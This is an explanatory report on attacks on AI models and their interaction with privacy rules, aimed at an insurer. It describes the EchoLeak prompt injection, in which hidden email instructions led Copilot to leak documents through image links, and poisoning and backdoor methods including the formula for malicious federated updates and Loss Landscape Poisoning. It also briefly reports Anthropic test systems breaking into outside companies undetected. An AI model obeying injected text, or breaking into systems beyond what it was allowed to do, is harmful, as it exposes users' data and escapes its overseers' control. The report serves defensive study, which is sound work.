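Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, reported in April that Anthropic was investigating possible unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model, through a supplier's systems. Using a model without permission breaks its access rules but does not change its weights.

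### Data theft through a workplace assistant

EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, is a well-documented example of data theft through prompt injection. It worked against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. The attacker sent an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email together with confidential documents. Following the instructions, it put details from those documents into the web address of an image. The employee's browser then requested the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker's server.

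The EchoLeak attack used an email to steal data through Microsoft's Copilot, without changing the model's weights. The employee who received the email did not have to open it or click on anything. Aim Security demonstrated the attack, and Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected. The demonstration showed that the attack worked on a commercial product, but not that criminals had used it.

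### Tampering from inside

The clearest public cases of people tampering with a company's models seem to involve insiders. In October 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. It said its commercial models were unaffected.

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation and bypassed its review process for such changes. The company did not name anyone, but its description suggests an insider. The change breached model integrity in a product with a large public audience, although it altered the model's instructions and not its weights.

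Both cases rest mainly on the companies' own statements.

| Case | Model integrity harmed | Surrounding software harmed | Personal data exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious models on Hugging Face | No altered production model known | Any machine that loaded them | No victims identified |
| Reused model names | In a test, by substituting a model | Cloud environments, in a test | No |
| Hugging Face intrusion | No evidence found | Yes | Not settled when Hugging Face disclosed it |
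| Miasma | None reported | Yes | Probably, through browser data |
| Cathedral | No | Yes | Yes, including salary records |
| EchoLeak | No, though hidden text steered the model | Weak controls on links and images | Possible; no customers affected, according to Microsoft |
| ByteDance | Yes, in a research model's training | Not established | None reported |
| Grok | Yes, through the system prompt | The process for approving changes | None reported |

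### What the surveys count

Individual cases cannot show how common attacks are, so companies often cite surveys. One of the most widely quoted is the *Cost of a Data Breach Report*. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts the study, and IBM sponsors and analyses it. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. They came from 16 countries and 17 industries, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

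IBM (2026) reports in its press release that more than 20 per cent of organisations that had suffered a breach had "a breach targeting AI models or applications". The law firm Alston & Bird gives the figure as 21 per cent, up from 13 per cent a year earlier. If one company in ten had a breach that year, breaches targeting AI would have affected only about 2 per cent of all companies.

The wording is also broad. IBM refers to breaches "targeting" AI, while Alston & Bird refer to incidents "involving" it, and neither gives the exact question Ponemon asked. The theft of chat logs from badly configured cloud storage might count under either description, even if the model was untouched. Many of the breaches seem to have been of this kind, since the most common causes were compromised applications, plug-ins or APIs (connections between programs) and errors in cloud settings, at 27 per cent each.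 Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic*, adds that it made almost no difference whether a company used an open-source or a proprietary model.

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92 per cent of the organisations with an AI breach lacked proper access controls for AI, and that 40 per cent of all the organisations used access controls on AI models and data. If the two figures measure the same thing, 8 per cent of those with an AI breach had controls, compared with nearly half of the others, which suggests that access controls help. But people who have just dealt with a breach are more likely to call their controls inadequate, so hindsight may explain some of the gap.

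The cost figures deserve more caution. IBM puts the average loss at $6.07 million for model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's outputs, and $5.89 million for prompt injection. About 126 organisations reported an AI breach of any kind, and each average is based on only some of them, so a few expensive cases could change either average considerably. IBM also sells software to prevent such breaches.

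Surveys can give very different figures for AI breaches. HiddenLayer, which sells protection for AI models, surveyed 250 IT leaders for its 2025 threat report, and 74 per cent said they definitely knew of an AI breach at their organisation in 2024. IBM's 2025 figure was 13 per cent for a mostly overlapping period, even though its sample contained only organisations with a breach. Differences in definitions and samples probably explain most of the gap, and neither figure measures how likely an attack on the insurer's claims model is.

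Some figures describe attackers who use AI, which is a separate problem from attacks on AI models. IBM found that AI helped carry out one in four malicious breaches, mostly through faked voices or videos and malware. Yildirim mentions a campaign against more than 1,200 websites in which a hacker reportedly used AI agents powered by DeepSeek and Claude Code to break into more than 100 over several weeks. Such attacks do not show that tampering with models has increased, though similar agents could steal the password to an insurer's checkpoint storage.

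### Why stolen data gets reported and altered models may not

Breaches of personal data are much more visible than some other incidents because the law often requires organisations to report them. Under the GDPR, an organisation that discovers such a breach must normally notify its regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. Many other countries and US states have similar laws.

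Suppose one intruder copies claimants' medical letters from an insurer, and another swaps the checkpoint of its claims model for one that overpays a certain garage. The insurer would almost certainly have to report the stolen letters. The swap might also count as a breach under the GDPR if the weights contain personal data, because the definition includes unlawful alteration of such data. Even then, the insurer could reasonably conclude that overpaying a garage puts no claimant at risk, and notify nobody under the GDPR.

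The AI Act fills only part of this gap. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. A provider that found a backdoor before anyone used it would usually not have to report it. The duty also depends on the high-risk rules, which the EU postponed. The insurer's claims model is probably not high-risk.

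Article 73 does help preserve evidence. Until it has informed the authorities, a provider investigating an incident may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the cause. If an engineer overwrites a poisoned checkpoint before anyone copies it, investigators may never learn what the attacker changed.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models commit to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days. The code does not cover the insurer's fine-tuned copy.

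The Digital Operational Resilience Act does require the insurer, as a financial firm, to report major technology incidents to its supervisor. Whether a swapped checkpoint is major would depend on factors such as the service affected, the number of customers and the financial loss. The law would not cover a retailer that used the same kind of model to approve refunds. Supervisors also don't normally publish individual reports, so other companies may not know about an incident even if it was reported properly.

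Voluntary disclosure is uneven too. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes prompt injection flaws in three coding agents. All three companies paid the researchers, but none published an advisory or gave the flaws CVE numbers, which security scanners use to recognise known flaws. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, at first dismissed the report about its Copilot agent. Customers with older versions may never learn that they are exposed. In HiddenLayer's 2025 survey, 45 per cent of respondents said their organisation had chosen not to report an AI security incident because it feared for its reputation.

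### Is tampering with weights rare, or just rarely found?

Tampering with model weights is probably rare. Stolen passwords and data are useful immediately, and an attacker can sell them without knowing anything about the victim's AI. To profit from altered weights, an attacker must know how the company uses the model, change it without disrupting its normal work, and arrange for the right input to reach it. Hugging Face's investigators looked for tampering with public models after a serious intrusion and found no evidence of it.

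But tampering would also be easy to miss. The Grok case became public because everyone could see the chatbot's strange replies, whereas a backdoored claims model could behave normally for months. Companies are often slow to discover even ordinary intrusions. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives IBM's average time to identify a breach as 183 days. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other* (2026), AI systems that Anthropic was testing broke into three outside companies undetected. Digital Watch's *AI breaches push data leak costs to new heights despite global decline* reports that 8 per cent of organisations in IBM's 2025 study did not know whether anyone had compromised their AI.

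A lack of public reports is stronger evidence that tampering is rare if each case is more likely to become public. If each case had a 50 per cent chance of becoming public, five cases would all stay secret only about 3 per cent of the time, so a lack of reports would be strong evidence. If the chance were 1 per cent, 70 cases would all stay secret about half the time. Nobody has measured that chance, but it is probably low for a well-made backdoor, because few companies compare the weights in a running server with an approved copy.

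Public reports are more useful for comparing types of attack than for estimating how often each type happens. Among the incidents that companies detect and disclose, theft of credentials and data is far more common than tampering with model weights. To estimate how often tampering happens, researchers would need many companies to check their deployed models regularly and publish the results, including when they find nothing.

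## Experiments on how security and privacy defences affect each other

Companies usually run several safeguards on the same model, and one can weaken another. If the insurer trains a model to resist altered photographs, for example, outsiders may find it easier to work out whose photographs it learned from. Researchers have tested dozens of such combinations, mostly on small image models.

### Overfitting and memorisation

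Duddu and colleagues explain these side effects through two properties of trained models. A model overfits when it does much better on its training data than on new data. It memorises a record when its answer for that record depends on having learned from it. The memorisation score of a record is

P(correct label, with the record in the training data) − P(correct label, without it).

To measure this, the insurer would train many models with one claim and many without it. If 90 per cent of the first group labelled the claim correctly and 30 per cent of the second did, the score would be 0.6. Unusual and mislabelled claims tend to score highest, because a model can't work out their labels from similar claims.

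Membership inference works because a model responds differently to records it has memorised, and a backdoor works only if the model memorises the trigger. A defence that changes how much a model memorises can therefore change both risks, even if its designers considered neither.

Duddu and colleagues predict a side effect by looking for a factor that links the defence to the risk. Adversarial training widens the gap between a model's confidence on training records and on new ones, which makes membership inference easier. But it also moves the boundary between labels further from most training records, which normally makes membership inference harder. An expert has to judge which factor matters more. The framework fits most of the published results in their survey, but it is more useful for choosing tests than for replacing them.

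The survey covers these pairs, among others:

| Defence | Risk | Effect on the risk | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Membership inference | Higher | Measured |
| Adversarial training | Reconstructing training records | Higher | Measured |
| Removing outliers to stop poisoning | Membership inference | Higher for the remaining records | Measured |
| Removing outliers to stop poisoning | Inferring a sensitive detail about a person | Higher | Measured |
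| Ownership watermark (a hidden mark that identifies stolen copies) | Membership inference and other privacy attacks | Higher | Conjectured from poisoning experiments |
| Differential privacy | Evasion | Usually higher, but lower with some settings | Measured |
| Differential privacy | Poisoning | Conflicting results | Measured |
| Differential privacy | Copying a model through its answers | Unknown | Not studied |

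Outliers are the easiest records to identify as training data. Surprisingly, when a developer retrains the model without them, it memorises other records instead, and those become easier to identify. A filter against poisoning could therefore shift a privacy risk from one group of claimants to another.

Differential privacy can make evasion easier because DP-SGD leaves training records closer to the boundary between labels, so a smaller change can push them across it. It can also make a model look more robust than it is. Many attacks follow the slope of the loss, and DP-SGD can make that slope useless to them, while attacks that don't need the slope still succeed. Some experiments found that DP-SGD helped against poisoning, but later work traced the improvement to particular settings for the noise and the cap on each update, so the insurer can't assume that every private training run gives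 the same protection.

### Adversarial training and membership inference

Suppose an outsider has a claimant's photograph of a damaged car and wants to know whether the insurer used it to train its image model. The outsider submits the photograph and checks how confident the model is in the label it gives. If confidence averages 98 per cent for training photographs and 95 per cent for new ones, a single score reveals very little.

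Adversarial training makes the model fit a small region around each training photograph, and the fit is often worse around photographs it has never seen. The averages might then be 95 per cent for training photographs and 75 per cent for unseen ones, which makes the two groups much easier to tell apart. The outsider can also alter a photograph slightly and see whether the label changes. If it doesn't, the photograph is more likely to have been in the training data.

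*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) measured this effect in image models trained with six defences against evasion. The attacker's advantage over a coin toss was up to 4.5 times as large as it was against models with ordinary training. For example, if an attacker guessed correctly 55 per cent of the time against an ordinary model, an advantage 4.5 times as large would raise that to 72.5 per cent.

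*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a survey of attacks on self-driving cars, describes a broad trade-off between robustness and privacy, including for defences that come with a proof. Experiments suggest that developers can reduce this trade-off. *DeMem* (2024) first tested adding differential privacy to adversarial training. The noise did the most harm to records that had a low privacy risk but were essential for robustness. *DeMem* then tested a method that reduces memorisation, which gave a better balance between robustness and privacy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs.

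The evidence is also mixed for model inversion, the reconstruction of training data such as faces. Experiments in 2019 found that adversarial training made inversion easier. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes the privacy of some models to their reliance on the fragile features that adversarial examples exploit. If so, improving either robustness or privacy would weaken the other. But *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that adversarially trained models leaked far less than this theory predicts, and that two recent privacy defences seemed to avoid the expected loss of robustness.

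Nobody appears to have tested directly whether adversarial training makes membership inference easier in language models. Other experiments show that the risk would probably be greatest in fine-tuned models, which are much more exposed than large pretrained ones. According to *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), attacks on large pretrained models often fail because each passage is a tiny part of the training text and the model learns from it only a few times. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, may reduce memorisation.

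*Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found that stronger attacks can succeed even on pretrained models. These attacks require training other models for comparison, which takes a lot of computation. Larger models were not always more at risk, but examples that appeared later in training tended to be. The insurer's 200,000 claims come last in training, so it should measure how well membership inference works before and after any adversarial training that uses them.

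### Watermarks and private training

A company that fears theft can watermark its model. The usual method is to add out-of-place training examples with labels the owner chose, such as traffic signs labelled as animals. If a suspect model gives the same odd labels, it is probably a copy.

In *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, Szyller and Asokan (2022) trained more than 1,000 small image models to test whether watermarks work alongside other defences. They used the MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 datasets. Each watermark had 100 images, and differentially private training used DP-SGD with ε = 3.

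| Measure | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark recognised, no other defence | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| Watermark recognised, with DP-SGD | 36% | 30% | 12% |
| Watermark recognised, with adversarial training | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Accuracy on adversarial examples, adversarial training alone | 95% | 69% | 82% |
| Accuracy on adversarial examples, with a watermark too | 88% | 51% | 65% |

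Private training largely erased the watermark because it limits how much a model can learn from a few odd examples. With ten possible labels, guessing would get about 10 of the 100 images right, so a score of 36 might still help an owner prove theft, but a score of 12 would be almost useless. The watermark survived adversarial training, but the model became easier to fool. Szyller and Asokan suspect that the odd labels create small areas where a slight change to an image changes the model's answer.

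A watermark of this kind is a backdoor planted by the model's owner, so private training may weaken an attacker's backdoor too. In the earlier two-label example, the poisoning guarantee at ε = 3 would not cover even one changed record, yet DP-SGD suppressed most of the effect of 100 such records. However, an attacker might design images to survive private training, which the owner had not done here.

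The pattern reversed for "radioactive data", which marks a dataset by slightly altering some of its images. Private training weakened this mark but left it detectable, while adversarial training erased it. A third method, dataset inference, worked with both defences because it adds nothing to the owner's data and only looks for signs that a suspect model learned from it. But it sometimes wrongly flagged models that had learned from similar data.

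Weaker settings did not resolve the conflicts. Szyller and Asokan then trained the watermark separately, without the privacy noise, which restored recognition to 97 per cent on MNIST, 99 per cent on Fashion-MNIST and 67 per cent on CIFAR-10. They question whether the usual privacy guarantee still holds when part of the training has no noise, although the watermark images contain no private data. The same separation helped little with adversarial training.

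### Predicting conflicts before training

Testing every combination is expensive, so Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, propose a quick check called Def\Con. For each pair of defences, in the order in which the company applies them, it works like this:

1. If both act at the same stage (before, during or after training), they conflict if the second changes the whole model or dataset, because it may override the first.
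2. If they act at different stages, they conflict only if the first relies on a weakness that the second removes.

A watermark planted before training relies on a backdoor, for example. Any later measure that removes backdoors will probably remove the watermark too.

Def\Con correctly classified seven of eight pairs of defences from earlier studies and 27 of 30 new pairs. Among the new pairs, it identified all 22 that worked together but missed three of the eight that conflicted. Different settings later resolved one of the missed conflicts. Missing a conflict is more dangerous than reporting a false one, because a company would deploy both defences believing that they work.

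One of the missed conflicts was between two security safeguards. The researchers trained models to resist adversarial examples and then pruned them, removing some weights to disable a backdoor. Accuracy on adversarial examples fell from 77 to 46 per cent for photographs of clothing and from 37 per cent to zero for photographs of faces. A company that tested only its privacy controls against its security safeguards would miss this problem.

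The 30 pairs also included a possible substitute for the watermark that private training erases. A company can change a small share of the model's answers, 0.2 per cent in this test, to form a mark that carries over to any copy trained on those answers. This worked with DP-SGD because the company adds the mark after training. It would help against a rival who copies a model by querying it, but not against someone who steals the checkpoint.

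Def\Con does not account for how much a combination reduces accuracy. The tests also left out ten pairs in which both defences act during training, including adversarial training with differential privacy. The flowchart predicts a conflict for those pairs, but other researchers have redesigned the training process to combine some of them.

### Federated learning and hidden updates

In federated learning, several organisations train one model without pooling their data. Suppose 20 insurers want a joint fraud model. In each round, a server sends them the current model, each insurer trains it on its own claims, and the server averages the new weights they send back. Each insurer keeps its claims, but the weights it sends can reveal something about those claims.

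Secure aggregation hides the individual updates from the server. In a common design, each pair of insurers agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. These numbers, called masks, cancel out when the server adds up the updates. Here three insurers change a single weight, and insurer C is malicious:

| Insurer | True change | Masks | Number the server receives |
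|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +11, +5 | 18 |
| B | 3 | −11, +20 | 12 |
| C | 40 | −5, −20 | 15 |
| Total | 45 | 0 | 45 |

The server gets the correct total but can't detect that C's change is far larger than the others. In real systems, the masks make every number look random.

A server that sees only the total of the updates can't use the standard defences against poisoned updates, because they need the individual updates. Multi-Krum keeps the updates closest to the others and discards the rest. Trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values for each weight before averaging.

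Some designs try to provide both protections with cryptographic proofs. In RoFL, published by researchers at ETH Zurich in 2021, each participant hides its update and proves that the update is no larger than an agreed limit. The server can check the proof without seeing the update. If the limit were 5, insurer C could not submit 40, but it could still submit a harmful 5. EIFFeL, from 2022, lets the participants agree on other rules that every update must meet, but an attacker who knows the rules can design an update to meet them.

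### Poisoning under local differential privacy

Local differential privacy also protects updates by having each participant add noise to its update before sending it. This doesn't give the guarantee against poisoning that applies when one trusted party adds the noise, because a malicious participant can skip the noise and change its whole update, not just one record.

Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, tested three such systems with 20 participants, two of them malicious. Without an attack, the models mislabelled 19 to 22 per cent of Fashion-MNIST images. The strongest attacks raised this to about 90 per cent, no better than guessing among ten labels. These attacks did nearly as much damage when the malicious participants added the noise that local differential privacy requires.

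In the most effective attacks, the malicious participants estimate what the honest ones will send and calculate the update that moves the average to a chosen target. With N participants, n of them malicious, each malicious one aims to send

(N × target − (N − n) × honest estimate) / n.

If the 18 honest participants send 1 for some weight and the two attackers want the average across all 20 to be −1, each attacker must send (20 × −1 − 18 × 1) / 2 = −19. A server that could see the individual updates would easily notice that value.

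Wang and colleagues therefore added Multi-Krum and trimmed mean. With three malicious participants, the basic attacks on Fashion-MNIST often did little damage against Multi-Krum. But adaptive attacks, which kept the poisoned updates close to the honest ones, raised the error rate above 60 per cent in two of the three systems. In the third, attacks on the simpler images needed four or five malicious participants to have much effect.

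The privacy noise also restricts the server's choice of defence. One system replaces each weight with one of two permitted values before a participant sends it. The server then can't judge an update by its size or test it as a working model, and using a trimmed mean is impractical.

These adaptive attacks assume that the attacker can read the honest participants' updates on their way to the server, which encrypted connections should prevent. In two of the systems, ε was 13 for the simpler images and 85 for CIFAR-10, so the formal privacy guarantee was very weak. The main tests also compare different attacks rather than training with and without noise, so they show that local differential privacy does not stop poisoning, but they do not show that it makes poisoning easier.

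### Poisoning that exposes someone else's data

Poisoning usually changes what a model does, but it can also make a model reveal data the attacker has never seen. *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* (2024) notes that earlier attacks of this kind also made the model less accurate, so a company might have noticed them.

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids this drawback. The attacker knows the form of a secret in the training data, such as a record stating Alice's US Social Security number, but not the secret itself. The attacker adds 100 records with the same wording but random wrong numbers, and arranges for training to raise the loss on those numbers. Ordinary training lowers the loss on the true number at the same time, so the model learns it as a sharp exception among similar records.

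An attacker who controls the training code can raise the loss directly. In one test on GPT-2 Small, an old model with 124 million weights, this increased the probability of the model producing the secret number from 7 to 92 per cent. An attacker who can only supply data instead puts a short string of specially chosen tokens before each wrong number. Ordinary training on that record then moves the weights in almost the opposite direction, away from the wrong number.

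The data-only attack also worked on larger models. The researchers planted 100 invented secrets in the training data of Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights, then fine-tuned the models with LoRA. Without poisoning, neither model gave any secret a probability above 10 per cent. After poisoning, both gave at least 98 of the secrets a probability above 50 per cent, while average scores on standard tests fell by no more than two percentage points. In federated learning, a single malicious participant among ten could expose the others' secrets.

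In a test on GPT-2 Small, the attack worked best with 100 poisoned records per secret. Using 50 had little effect, and using 500 or 1,000 weakened the attack. The researchers made 20 passes over the training data, which encourages memorisation, so a company that makes one or two passes might see less leakage.

DP-SGD stopped the models from writing out the secrets. Al Mamun and colleagues then tried to recover them by calculating the model's loss on many candidate numbers and on slight variations of each. The true number should have a much lower loss than its variations. They conclude that this attack defeats differential privacy as companies commonly use it.

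Their results support the narrower conclusion that running DP-SGD is not enough and that a company has to check what ε it achieved. The true number ranked first only when the noise was so weak that ε was infinite, which means there was no privacy guarantee. At ε = 10, it was somewhere in the top 100 candidates but scored below the average of the decoys, which is weak evidence of a leak. The model trained at ε = 10 was also much worse at predicting text than the one trained with almost no noise.

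The insurer's claims model can return only a queue name, so it can't reveal a policy number, but a model that drafts letters to claimants could. Before training one, the insurer could add invented policy numbers to a test copy of the data, surround some with poisoned records, and check whether a model trained on that copy reveals those numbers more often than the others. A standard backdoor test would probably miss this problem, because the model behaves normally until someone asks it to fill in a missing policy number.

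### Deletion requests that activate poisoning

People can sometimes require a company to erase their personal data, and the company may then retrain its model without that data. An attacker can exploit this by planting poisoned examples in the training data, along with camouflage examples that cancel out their effect. The trained model therefore passes its tests. The attacker then asks the company to delete the camouflage, and the poison takes effect when the company retrains.

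In 2022, Jimmy Di and colleagues used this attack to make image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and two subsets of ImageNet mislabel one chosen image. The model labelled the image correctly when its training data included both the poison and the camouflage, and wrongly after it was retrained without the camouflage. UBA-Inf, an attack published in 2024, similarly uses camouflage to keep a backdoor inactive until the camouflage is deleted.

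Careful deletion does not prevent this attack, because the attack depends on the company removing the camouflage completely. To use it against the insurer, a fraudster would need to get enough claims into the training data and then have the right ones erased. The insurer may also have legal grounds to keep some claims. If it does retrain, security tests on the old model no longer apply to the new one.

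### Which safeguards to test together

In the experiments, safeguards interfere with each other in two main ways. Some, such as differential privacy, adversarial training, outlier removal and deletion, change what the model learns. Others, such as secure aggregation, hide information that another safeguard needs. A safeguard that does neither can be tested separately. For example, the insurer doesn't have to retest its signature check for every value of ε.

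For the rest, the insurer should test the finished model with all its safeguards in place. Five safeguards can form 26 combinations of two or more, but the insurer needs to test only the one it plans to use, and to retest it after changing a setting. Each test should measure accuracy on ordinary inputs and resistance to evasion, poisoning and membership inference. *Amulet* (2025) presents a software library for testing how a defence against one risk affects other risks, and notes that nobody has yet comprehensively evaluated the factors behind these effects.

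How well the results apply to large models depends on why the defences conflict. Secure aggregation hides a poisoned update however many weights the model has. Loss Landscape Poisoning worked on models with up to 13 billion weights, the size of many models that companies fine-tune. The figures for watermarks and adversarial training come from small image models, most of them trained from scratch, and are a poor guide to a fine-tuned language model. In the watermark tests, for example, private training reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92 to 38 per cent. Developers now often pretrain on public data and use private training only for fine-tuning, which usually reduces accuracy much less.

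## How companies keep security safeguards working when privacy settings change

A company that investigates an attack on its model needs records of what the model received and what it did. The GDPR limits such records. Organisations may collect only the personal data they need, a principle called data minimisation, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The insurer's prompts consist mostly of claimants' letters, so a log kept as evidence of attacks also contains a second copy of people's medical histories.

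Deleting everything immediately would hide attacks that only show up across many requests. Suppose a dishonest garage sends an insurer 60 repair estimates, each with a slightly different hidden instruction. The insurer's filter blocks documents with a suspicion score above 0.5, but each estimate scores 0.4, so all 60 get through. If most garages average 0.05, anyone who saw the 60 scores together would investigate. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a similar attack called best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker submits hundreds of slightly different wordings of the same request, hoping the model will accept one. To catch either attack, a company has to store some information about each request, though it may not need the request's text.

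### Logging rules in the AI Act and the GDPR

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Both articles allow other laws, particularly data protection law, to set a different period. These duties start in December 2027 for Annex III systems. They apply only to high-risk systems, so they would cover the insurer's health-pricing model but probably not its claims model.

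Keeping logs for six months may not be enough for security. IBM puts the average time to identify a breach at 183 days, so an insurer that deleted its logs as soon as it was allowed to could lose the record of how an attack began just as it discovered the attack.

The Act specifies log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras that recognise faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the input data that led to a match. Providers of other systems can probably record a reference to a document instead of its text.

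CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft logging standard prEN 18229-1, includes changes in security status, accuracy and data integrity among the events that a log can record. If a possible harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. The committee submitted the draft for public enquiry in May 2026, and the catalogue lists May 2027 as the publication date.

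CEN also explains that traceability under Article 12 means the logs must contain enough information to verify that the system conformed to the version placed on the market and ran within its intended purpose. The insurer could verify the version without using any claimant's data by recording the checkpoint's hash each time a server loads it. It would need some information about the inputs to show that staff used the model only for its intended purpose.

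Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for keeping personal data in a log. One possible basis is a legitimate interest that the rights of the people concerned do not override. Recital 49 recognises network and information security as a legitimate interest if the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. It lists public authorities, emergency response teams and suppliers of networks and security services. Insurers are not listed, but an insurer can make the same argument about its own systems.

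Recital 49 does not let the insurer log everything. A regulator could ask why the security team needs a claimant's whole letter if a score and a hash would be enough. Health data also needs a separate justification under Article 9 of the GDPR, and legitimate interest does not qualify. The insurer therefore has a good legal reason to keep medical details out of its security log.

### What zero data retention leaves in place

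The insurer runs its claims model on servers it rents, so it decides what to log. If it also pays for a hosted model to draft letters to claimants, that model's provider may keep prompts and outputs too, mainly to detect misuse. Zero data retention limits what the provider keeps, but the large providers still screen what customers send.

In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, even from customers that had zero data retention for other models. OpenAI announced a different approach in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Its Private Safety Processing looks for patterns across related requests while the content stays in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company sees an alert's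 category and severity but not the content behind it.

Anthropic announced a similar design, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), in September. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send alerts directly to the customer.

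Older arrangements also remain in place. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists a "legacy" form of zero retention that normally excludes the Fable and Mythos models. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days unless it has approved a customer for stricter terms. Google's rules depend on the customer's model and contract, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. Microsoft's "modified abuse monitoring" lets approved customers switch off storage and human review. The table compares Microsoft's terms from May 2026 with the other companies' terms from November and December.

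| Arrangement | Screening that continues | Content the provider may keep | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, zero data retention | Each request, or related requests together with Private Safety Processing | Images that may show child sexual abuse | Reviewers, for those images |
| Anthropic, legacy zero data retention | Each request | Flagged prompts and outputs, for up to 2 years | Not stated in the retention terms |
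| Anthropic, standard terms for Fable and Mythos | Patterns across requests | Everything for 30 days, and flagged content for up to 2 years | A small group of approved reviewers, for example after a flag |
| Anthropic, EFS with customer storage | Patterns across requests | Normally none, because the customer stores it | The customer's own staff |
| Google, most of its own models | Automated checks of requests | Suspicious prompts, for up to 90 days | Authorised Google employees |
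| Google, other developers' advanced models | All prompts and responses | Everything, for up to 30 days | Authorised Google employees, for flagged prompts |
| Microsoft, modified abuse monitoring | Automated review may continue | None | Nobody at Microsoft |

Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, a negotiated contract, are exempt by default from prompt logging for most of Google's own models. For advanced models from other developers, including Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra, customers need the developer's approval to avoid logging. For one version of Gemini 4 Argon, Google Cloud describes its logging for Master Agreement customers as "ZDR-aligned" (ZDR stands for zero data retention), although the logs can hold prompts and responses for 30 days. These logs stay in the customer's environment, and Google's staff do not review them.

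A provider may keep the results of its safety checks even if it deletes all the content it checked. Anthropic, for example, retains its safety classifiers' results under zero retention to enforce its usage policy.

These checks mainly look for customers or intruders who misuse a model, for example to develop cyberattacks. Anthropic also looks for signs that someone has stolen a customer's credentials, which could help the insurer. But a hidden sentence in a garage's estimate might not trigger any of these checks, and under zero retention the provider would normally have no copy to help the insurer investigate. The insurer needs its own security log in either case.

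Providers can also change the retention or review terms for a particular customer. After written notice, OpenAI can make a model ineligible for zero retention if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that its classifiers flag. If automated checks find signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may ask the customer to accept human review, and a customer that refuses risks having its access restricted. Anthropic applies its two-year exception to zero retention in general but describes EFS as requiring no human review by its employees. Before signing, the insurer should ask what would happen to a flagged letter under EFS.

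Microsoft warns that its abuse detection may be less accurate without human review, but does not estimate by how much. EFS instead gives the review to the customer, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer then has to staff the alert queue. An insurer that chose EFS but assigned nobody to read the alerts could end up with less protection than before.

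### Features that bypass or break a setting

Zero retention usually covers only some of a provider's features. OpenAI excludes stored files, batches and fine-tuning jobs, among others, and Anthropic excludes stored files and code execution. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on its system to block an excluded feature. An engineer who started uploading claimants' letters as stored files could move them outside the zero-retention arrangement without seeing an error. The system does block most excluded features under Anthropic's separate arrangement for US health data.

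Default settings can cause the same problem. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* explains that one of its interfaces stores conversations unless the customer's software disables storage. Some Gemini models also save cached data to disk for up to 24 hours by default. Customers can turn off both, but those who use Google Search to ground a model's answers must accept up to three days of storage.

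If storage for abuse monitoring is off, a Microsoft customer's account shows a property called ContentLogging with the value "false". Otherwise, the property does not appear. The insurer could have a program check this every day and warn both the security team and the privacy office if it changes. Microsoft offers the option to turn off this storage only to customers managed by its account teams or in eligible programmes, and may apply stricter criteria to some advanced models.

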